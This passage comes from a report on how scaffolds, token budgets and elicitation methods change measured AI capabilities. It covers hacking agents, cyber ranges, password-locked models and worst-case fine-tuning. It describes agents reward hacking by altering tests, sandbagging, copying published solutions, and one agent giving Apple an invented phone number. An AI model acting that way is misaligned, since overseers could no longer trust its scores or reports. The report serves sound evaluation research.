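In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the models the same questions with and without answer options. Scores on the safety benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points between the two formats, but some of that difference may come from the scoring, because Gringras scored each format with a different method. Within each format, a scaffold that showed every worker the full question made almost no difference. The models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 on multiple-choice questions both with and without the scaffold, and on open questions they gave 837 with it and 843 without.

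These averages hide large differences between models. On the questions about agreeing with a mistaken user, the scaffold that splits up questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. So even when the average effect is small, a particular model's safety score may change a lot with a different scaffold.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small, fixed computing budget of 8 GPU-hours on H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Performance on a benchmark of hacking exercises improved by more than 40% relative to the starting point, without outside help. For example, a success rate of 50% would rise to more than 70%. An attacker would not need to be a well-funded organisation to do this, so a test of the unimproved agent would give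 a poor picture of the risk.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A weak scaffold leaves more room for improvement, and a broken one leaves the most. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a 54-point difference caused by poor installation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for software work, and 34% in a general-purpose one. The difference between the best and worst scaffolds is a useful warning to people who compare models, but for a tester who has already chosen a good scaffold, what matters is the difference between that one and the best, which is often much smaller.

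Further training can also remove the need for a better scaffold, as METR's experiment suggests. The GPT-4 base model could barely work as an agent, but post-training made it six times as successful with the same simple scaffold. Some models, however, overfit to one scaffold. In work by Thangarajah and colleagues, cited by Liu and Han, models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. A tester who puts such a fine-tuned model in an unfamiliar scaffold will underestimate its abilities.

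A scaffold helps most when it supplies something the model lacks, so its effect depends on the type of task. A good coding model can already search files, edit them and run tests from a command line, so extra tools for these jobs add little. On GAIA, the answer may be on a website that a better search tool can find. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted setup kept reasoning that the standard one discarded between turns.

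Tools can also inflate a score by supplying the answer. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, where programmers publish their code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied published solutions on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114, about a third, depended on finding a published solution, which a model cannot do for a bug that nobody has fixed.

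Two equally good scaffolds may also not stay equal because one uses more tokens than the other. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of no more than 8 points between three scaffolds for the same model, but one used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Under a tight token budget, the scaffold that uses fewer tokens would have a large advantage.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

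If better models need less help, the problem of outdated tests might gradually disappear. Results on software repair support this idea. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, although it covers fewer scaffolds for these newer models.

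Pimpale and colleagues had expected the gap to persist. They forecast that by January 2026 leading models would solve 54% of the tasks in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best one. In the survey, the gap for Opus 4.5 is less than a point. It solves 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, about as simple as a scaffold can be, which is far above the forecast for a simple scaffold, and 77.6% in the more elaborate OpenHands.

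Part of the narrowing occurs because a model that solves nearly every task has little room to improve. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in Claude Code, so a better scaffold could add at most 0.6 points. Counting failures instead of successes removes some of this effect. In the survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 66.4% of tasks with the worst scaffold and 46.4% with the best, a 30% reduction. Liu and Han's best scaffold for Opus 5.5 cut failures from 6.9% to 4.9%, a 29% reduction. The 29% figure is very uncertain because it depends on a few tasks, but it gives no sign that scaffolds have become less useful for the tasks that remain hard.

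*Beyond the Model* (2026) tests the idea more directly by running successive models in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. On software repair, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6 points to 2.67 among Qwen models, but DeepSeek models showed no steady trend. On ProgramBench, a different kind of programming task, the pattern reversed, and only the newest models could consistently use OpenCode well. The paper suggests that developers may have trained recent models specifically on software repair, which would make them less dependent on a scaffold for that task.

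Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would show smaller gaps. On the easier GAIA questions, with faulty runs removed, the prediction held for Anthropic's models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the best model gained as much as the weakest. Starace concludes that the gap does not reliably shrink. But between the two scaffolds with equal tools, the gaps on the harder questions were 26, 4 and 1, which fits the prediction. How a scaffold divides up the work seems to matter less for better models, but they can still gain a lot from a better way to find information.

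Some enhancements even help stronger models more than weaker ones. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that chain of thought usually helped large models more than small ones, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest recent case, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are among the most capable models available and still score far higher in the adapted setup. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the gap shrinks on kinds of work for which developers have trained their models heavily. Dangerous-capability tests cover many tasks that developers have good reason not to train for, so this claim offers little reassurance about those tests.

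Nearly all these studies compare scaffolds that existed at the same time, so they can estimate how much testers missed when they ran the test but not how much later inventions will add. In one exception, cited by Liu and Han, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran a fixed model through 35 consecutive releases of the same scaffold. They found no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled. But popular scaffolds can have more than two releases a day, so 35 releases may cover only a few weeks of small changes. The scaffold that greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games was a new design, and testers could not have predicted its effect from the average gain of routine updates.

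## How measured ability depends on inference compute

Anyone with enough money can raise a model's token budget, without having to invent a new scaffold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a model that, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, had an 80% chance of finishing hacking exercises that take an expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, the same model had the same chance on exercises that take an expert about four hours. Both results are correct for their budgets, so AISI recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots performance against inference compute, instead of a single score.

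### What a model does with extra tokens

A longer attempt gives a model time to find its mistakes. An agent that repairs software might write a faulty fix, run the tests, read the error message and try something else. Older models often wasted the extra time because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from an error. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that this changed in about November 2025, and that models released since then could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

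A long attempt eventually fills the context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. The scaffold can then replace the earlier work with the model's summary of it, much as the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup condensed long sessions. This can keep an attempt going for tens of millions of tokens, but the model loses any detail it left out of the summary.

Testers can also let the model submit another answer after a wrong one, or they can run several attempts from scratch and count the task as solved if any succeeds. New attempts help when a model settles early on a bad plan, since another attempt may start with a better one.

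### AISI's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured what these methods add when the scaffold stays the same. Their main experiment used three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all in a ReAct scaffold. The models worked on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems
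- Humanity's Last Exam, with expert questions from many subjects
- TerminalBench, with jobs to do at a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with software to repair
- HealthBench, with medical conversations that a second model marks against doctors' criteria

The paper also includes earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models. The newest model dates from April 2026, several releases before GPT-6.2 Astra.

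Each attempt in the main experiment could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold summarised earlier work once the context reached 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. To save money, another model ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

Every model made five attempts at each task without feedback, where it was told only that its answer had been saved. It made another five with feedback, where it was told whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods with no benchmark-specific tricks, so their results are a lower bound on what more inference compute can do.

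### How to draw a capability curve

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the height of the curve at t tokens is

y(t) = the number of attempts that had produced a correct answer by t tokens ÷ the number of all attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three attempts first produce a correct answer after 0.5 million, 2 million and 8 million tokens, respectively. The fourth runs out of tokens, and the fifth stops early because the model keeps repeating a wrong answer. The success-rate curve starts at zero, rises to 20% at 0.5 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 8 million, and stays there up to the cap.

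To find out whether a curve is still rising when the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues compare its height at the cap with its height at half the cap:

growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) ÷ log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. In the example, the curve rises from 40% at 5 million tokens to 60% at 10 million, so the growth is 20 ÷ 0.301, or about 66 points per tenfold increase. If the third success had come at 4 million tokens instead of 8 million, the growth would have been zero.

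McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if it grows by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. This is a strict standard for a small benchmark. Their FrontierMath set has only 12 problems, so each curve is based on 60 attempts, and a single success in the second half of the budget produces growth of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. On TerminalBench, with 430 attempts per curve, two such successes are enough to exceed the threshold. A curve that is "still rising" by this definition may therefore be rising very slowly.

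A tester can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by counting how many attempts had succeeded by each smaller number of tokens. But a model told it has only a million tokens might work differently from one told it has ten million. METR (2026) recommends telling the model its budget for this reason, and adds that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of coding agents that control robots, also draws its curves from recorded runs, but it needed new runs to test reasoning effort, a setting that affects the whole run. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 62.5% at medium effort to 69.0% at high, though with 200 runs at each level the difference could be due to chance.

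### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues looked up the budgets that other testers normally use and measured how much their own larger budgets added. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit time or the number of turns, so the researchers estimated how many tokens those limits allow. The last column of this table, calculated from the others, averages each gain over the increase in tokens.

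| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

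TerminalBench scores rose by only about 1 point, but the budget rose by little more than a third. The gain per tenfold increase in budget was larger than on Humanity's Last Exam. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the cap, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. So TerminalBench scores at the usual budget are close to those at the cap mainly because the usual budget is already large. HealthBench scores, by contrast, showed almost no gain from a budget 625 times larger.

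The figures after the ± sign give the spread across models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is nearly as large as the average gain, so a tester cannot just add 12 points to a score at the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. That test had 12 problems, so 11.7 points is fewer than two problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

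Readers often cannot tell how much inference compute a model used to get a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 42 of them did not state a token budget.

### Telling the model whether it was right

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models could not just try each option in turn. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gain was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

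The higher figure is relevant when users can easily check the result. A hacker can see whether an exploit worked, and a programmer can run the tests, but someone with an unanswered research question has no answer key to check against.

Even the scores without feedback are somewhat generous, because an attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A user who receives twelve different answers still has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small trial, a model asked to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

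### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or divide them among ten shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options at each benchmark's cap. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single long attempt solved 41.7% of the questions, while at least one of ten short attempts solved 60.6%. On HealthBench, the figures were 50.1% and 78.4%. On the other three benchmarks, the ten short attempts gained only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was close to the cap.

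*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for choosing between short attempts and long ones. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, its value for money is −ln(1 − p) ÷ c, which measures how quickly spending reduces the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose a short attempt costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time, while a long one costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time. The short attempt scores 0.22 and the long one 0.16. Ten independent short attempts also cost $10, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

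This calculation requires short attempts to have a real chance of success. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at tasks one at a time and found that successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The chance of success therefore stays low until the budget approaches that number, then rises steeply. If a task takes about 10 million tokens, a hundred attempts of 1 million tokens each will probably all fail.

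It also explains why the curve for a whole benchmark looks smooth. If four tasks need 1, 3, 9 and 27 million tokens, the model solves one more task each time the budget triples, so the average score rises by 25 points even though no single task improves gradually. AISI found roughly this pattern in its hacking exercises, where each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

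Newer models gain less from many short attempts. McFadyen and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test that gives newer models only short attempts will therefore miss more of what they can do, no matter how many attempts it allows.

### Harder tasks or fewer tokens

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models could not (reach), solves the same tasks more consistently (reliability), or needs fewer tokens to solve them (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. They measure reliability as the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed, and efficiency as the number of output tokens a success takes.

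Newer models had better reach on all six benchmarks that could be analysed this way, and better reliability on all but HealthBench. They were significantly more efficient on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. If newer models had only been more efficient, older ones could have caught up with a larger budget, but because reach also improved, they often would not catch up within the budgets tested. Giving an older model more tokens can close part of the gap with its successors, but on the hardest tasks it will probably need something else as well.

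### Cyber ranges

The clearest case of inference compute determining the result comes from The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network that an agent tries to break into. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) described the range, and McFadyen and colleagues reused its results. The agent starts with a foothold in a small company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, such as mapping the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

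No model that AISI tested could finish the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the 2.5 million cap AISI uses for its shorter exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Mythos version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expected performance to keep improving with budgets above 100 million tokens.

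An earlier version of Mythos Preview did less well, but the later version had different weights, so that improvement is separate from the effect of inference compute. The ranges had no active defenders, so finishing one does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

### How the budget changes a trend

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI measured this on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking exercises, using the successful attempt at each that used the fewest tokens. It roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only in these two fields. But it means a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and a high time horizon depends on those tasks.

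At the frontier, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is less certain because it probably extends beyond the tasks the models attempted. In an earlier post, AISI gave 12 hours as the length of the longest exercise in the set. According to the same post, success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI kept the cap at 2.5 million so it could compare new models with old ones, but acknowledged that this understates what they can do.

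The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Suppose the time horizon doubles every five months when testers use the small budget. A line 60% steeper has 1.6 times as many doublings in the same period, so the doubling time falls to 5 ÷ 1.6, or about 3.1 months. Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 5.3 hours with the small budget and 14.3 hours with the large one.

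Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that spending had much less effect. Its estimate of the doubling time stayed at around three months under different limits on the ratio of AI cost to human cost. The two results may be compatible, because a limit on that ratio allows more spending on longer tasks, whereas a cap of 2.5 million tokens is the same for a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one. Redwood also acknowledges that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the costs look lower than they are.

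Findings differ somewhat on whether newer models gain more from each extra token. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that curves shift upward over time and that the largest useful budget grows, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves for newer models on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little change on the other three benchmarks. AISI's 60% figure comes from the hacking exercises, where the effect was strongest, so applying it to medicine or general knowledge would be risky.

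### When a plateau is real

A flat curve can mean that the model has reached its limit, or that the test ended its attempts before it used all its available tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and few came near the token cap. Hardly any HealthBench attempt used 10 million tokens, so the flat curve up to that point does not show that medical reasoning of that length is useless. On TerminalBench, where more than a third of unsuccessful attempts ran out of tokens, the curves were still rising.

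Fresh attempts are a good way to check whether a plateau is the model's limit. HealthBench's curves levelled off within 16,000 tokens, yet dividing the budget among ten attempts raised the share of good answers by 28 percentage points. Some of that gain probably comes from marking errors. The model that marked the answers scored about 17% of them far too high and about as many far too low. These errors can cancel out in an average, but they inflate the result when the tester keeps the best of ten scores, so McFadyen and colleagues' argument that they cancel out does not hold here. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because the marker there almost never accepted a wrong answer.

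Two models can also have flat curves for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve levelled off because the model could not get far into the network, while Mythos Preview's levelled off because it had completed most of the steps. More tokens would not help either model much, but a better scaffold might get Sonnet further, and a harder range might show that Mythos can do more.

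AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which would be token budgets large enough that a model's performance has stopped rising. This is a sensible standard because it distinguishes a weak model from one whose test ended too soon. But it can show only that more tokens no longer help with a particular scaffold and set of rules. Better summaries or a new way of planning could make performance rise again.

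Testing with such budgets is expensive. The full evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues describe runs 107 tasks five times each with a cap of 50 million tokens per run, so it could use up to 26.75 billion tokens. They found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. But the short runs were much less useful for predicting which new tasks a model would solve with a larger budget, which is what a tester looking for dangerous abilities most needs to know. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that skips repeated runs once a score is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs. It doesn't shorten the remaining runs, each of which can still need hundreds of millions of tokens.

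### When longer attempts do harm

The curves in AISI's study can never fall, because an attempt stays marked correct once the model gives the right answer, whatever the model does next. So the curves cannot show whether a model later abandoned a right answer, as models did on HealthBench.

*Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on a family of web-browsing models, plots success against the number of steps the agent took. Very short attempts tended to fail because the agent answered too soon. Success was highest after a small number of steps and then declined steadily, and failed attempts often ran until they reached the step limit. The extra steps may not have caused the failures, since harder tasks take longer and a stuck agent may keep going. To find out, a tester would have to run the same tasks with different step limits.

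Long attempts can waste money even when they don't lower the score. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the token budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a useful target for a company choosing how to run its agents. It is a poor guide to risk, though, because an attacker who needs to break into only one valuable network may pay far more.

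### Cheaper tokens

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt at a hacking exercise cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An ordinary criminal can already afford this, and will be able to afford more tokens as prices fall. A curve of ability against inference compute measured this year therefore gives some idea of what the same weights will do for the same money in later years, as long as the curve extends to the number of tokens that money will then buy.

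Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. For their report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The decline is fastest when a score is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% after two years, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Even at the slower rate, the cost falls almost 5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, somewhat less than Emberson and Roodman's overall figure.

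These estimates include the effect of replacing old models with newer, cheaper ones, so they overstate how fast the token budget grows for any one set of weights. Suppose a model's success rate rises 5 points with each doubling of its token budget. If the price of running it halves in a year, the same money buys 5 more points. Applying the full 13-fold fall, which is 3.7 doublings, would wrongly predict a gain of more than 18 points. Better chips and software can make old models cheaper to run too, but Epoch's figures do not separate that part of the decline from the rest. A tester who wants to project a curve forward should therefore use the price history of the model in question.

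## Why findings of ability last longer than findings of inability

Later improvements, such as better scaffolds and cheaper tokens, may let a model solve a task it failed when tested, but they can't undo the fact that it has solved a task.

One success with any combination of method and budget is enough to show that a model can do X. That success sets a minimum for reachable capability, which does not fall as long as people keep the method that worked. Showing that the model cannot do X would require ruling out every combination, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a failed test rules out only the ones the tester tried.

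In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) made an early argument that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has got the best out of a model. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, on the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several.

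OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls the idea a commonplace. But according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), published results typically leave out how the testers elicited the ability. This omission matters more when a model fails, because readers need those details to judge how hard the testers tried, whereas a success shows that the model can do the task even if the details are missing.

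### How many failures are enough

Even if nobody ever finds a better method, a model may fail a test by bad luck. Suppose it has the same probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five failures, the bound is 45%. A model that succeeds 45% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about one test out of 20. The same calculation gives a lower bound when every attempt succeeds:

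| Independent attempts | Highest plausible success rate if all fail | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

A model that failed a task in all five of the attempts McFadyen and colleagues gave it without feedback might still solve that task nearly half the time. Sixty failures are much better evidence, but they may not reassure someone worried about an attacker with time to retry. The model might still succeed 5% of the time, which would give it an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

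How a tester spreads the attempts also matters. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 12 tasks, the 60 failures imply an average success rate of at most about 5%. But the model could still succeed 45% of the time at one of the tasks, because that would add less than 4 points to the average.

All these bounds hold only for the configuration that the tester ran. Attempts that share a scaffold also share its faults, so running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that scaffold. Someone who repeated the original test of GPT-4 Turbo a thousand times would have measured the 5% very precisely without finding the 71%.

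### What can undermine a success

A finding of ability lasts only if the tester has correctly understood the model's success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that test questions often leak into training data, directly or as close paraphrases. A model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. An agent with web access can also look the answer up, as a leading model did on many SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks.

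Agents also cheat through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by changing the tests that check their code. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier experiments and found that this is common when agents run without supervision. Mowshowitz warns of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. Reward hacking can't be detected from the score alone, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did.

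A success may also depend on help that a real user would not have, such as feedback on whether each answer is right. If a model succeeds only with that feedback, the lasting finding is that the model can reach the right answer when someone else can recognise it.

Some successes can't be repeated later because the world has changed. An agent that broke into a network last year will fail this year if the owner has repaired the flaw it used, even with the same weights and scaffold. Changes can also help an agent. Kapoor and colleagues note that the amount of information on the internet grows, so an agent that repeats a test a year later may find help that did not exist the first time.

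These problems are serious, but a tester can deal with most of them by blocking the web, reading the logs, withholding feedback and running the task again. Later inventions can't overturn a success that passes these checks, but no check can rule out that they will overturn a failure. Failures are also easier to fake, because a model can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't succeed at something beyond its ability. Kapoor and colleagues told their own agent that they were testing it, partly for this reason.

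### A single demonstration

That agent took part in an open-world evaluation, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task, usually outside a controlled test environment, and researchers closely study what it does. Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included signing certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The model worked in a scaffold called OpenClaw on a virtual Mac and had its own email account and wide permissions.

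The researchers fixed faults in the setup during two dry runs that ended before submission. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

The agent needed human help five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth time, which was avoidable, the agent had lost track of login details the researchers had already given it. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

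Later research cannot overturn the finding that Opus 4.6 got an app into the store with very little help. But the finding is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, by the same 95% standard as before. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation because they want early warning of abilities that may soon be widespread, and one success is enough for that.

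The trial shows that Opus 4.6 can publish an app, but showing that it can make a good one would take other evidence. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and the agent gave Apple an invented phone number.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A claim that a model is reliable is more like a claim of inability than a report of a single success. "The model always gets this right" covers every attempt and every wording of the question, so one failure refutes it.

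Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, distinguish a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once in several attempts, from its floor, what it does every time. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and their ceiling was 100%. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Across the 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent to 80.1 for the least.

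These figures probably overstate how often models get everyday questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. But the results show that a model with a perfect ceiling can still be unreliable at things people find simple.

The best a model can do matters more when someone can retry easily and needs only one success, as many attackers do. What it can do reliably matters more when errors have serious consequences or work has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, it will finish a job of 20 independent steps without an error only about 54% of the time.

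A low floor, like any other inability, can be temporary. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the benchmark in six months. New models came out during that time, so this progress isn't evidence that the older ones became more reliable. For a model with fixed weights, the obvious remedy is more reasoning, but it helped much less with images than with text, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Better image tools might help more.

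### Abilities hidden behind a password

A tester who claims that a model cannot do something has to show that they searched well enough for a method that works. This is hard to judge with an ordinary model because nobody knows the full extent of its abilities. Some researchers therefore hide a known ability in a model and measure how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, one programming model with 7 billion weights wrote code like a model with 1 billion. A tester who didn't know about the password would have concluded that the model was bad at programming.

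The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

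Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability in many cases when they had no good examples but could recognise a good answer. Results were worse when the examples were often wrong or when the model could not imitate them well. This is a problem for abilities beyond those of human experts, because no expert can write good examples of them.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues used a method based on circuit-breaking to make the hidden abilities harder to recover. Circuit-breaking disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce certain kinds of output. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting still recovered the ability, and combining techniques helped. Steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not work. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered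 the hidden abilities.

Failure under prompting alone is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do something, while failure that persists after good fine-tuning is much stronger evidence. But both studies measured recovery against what the model could do with the password, so they could not show whether a better scaffold would have taken it beyond that level. The researchers had also added the locks themselves, and an ability hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out.

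### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

In August 2025, OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone train the model further, and it used fine-tuning to inform the release decision. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what the most capable attackers could do with the model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

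The researchers trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold. The fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3 overall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training. OpenAI then released the model.

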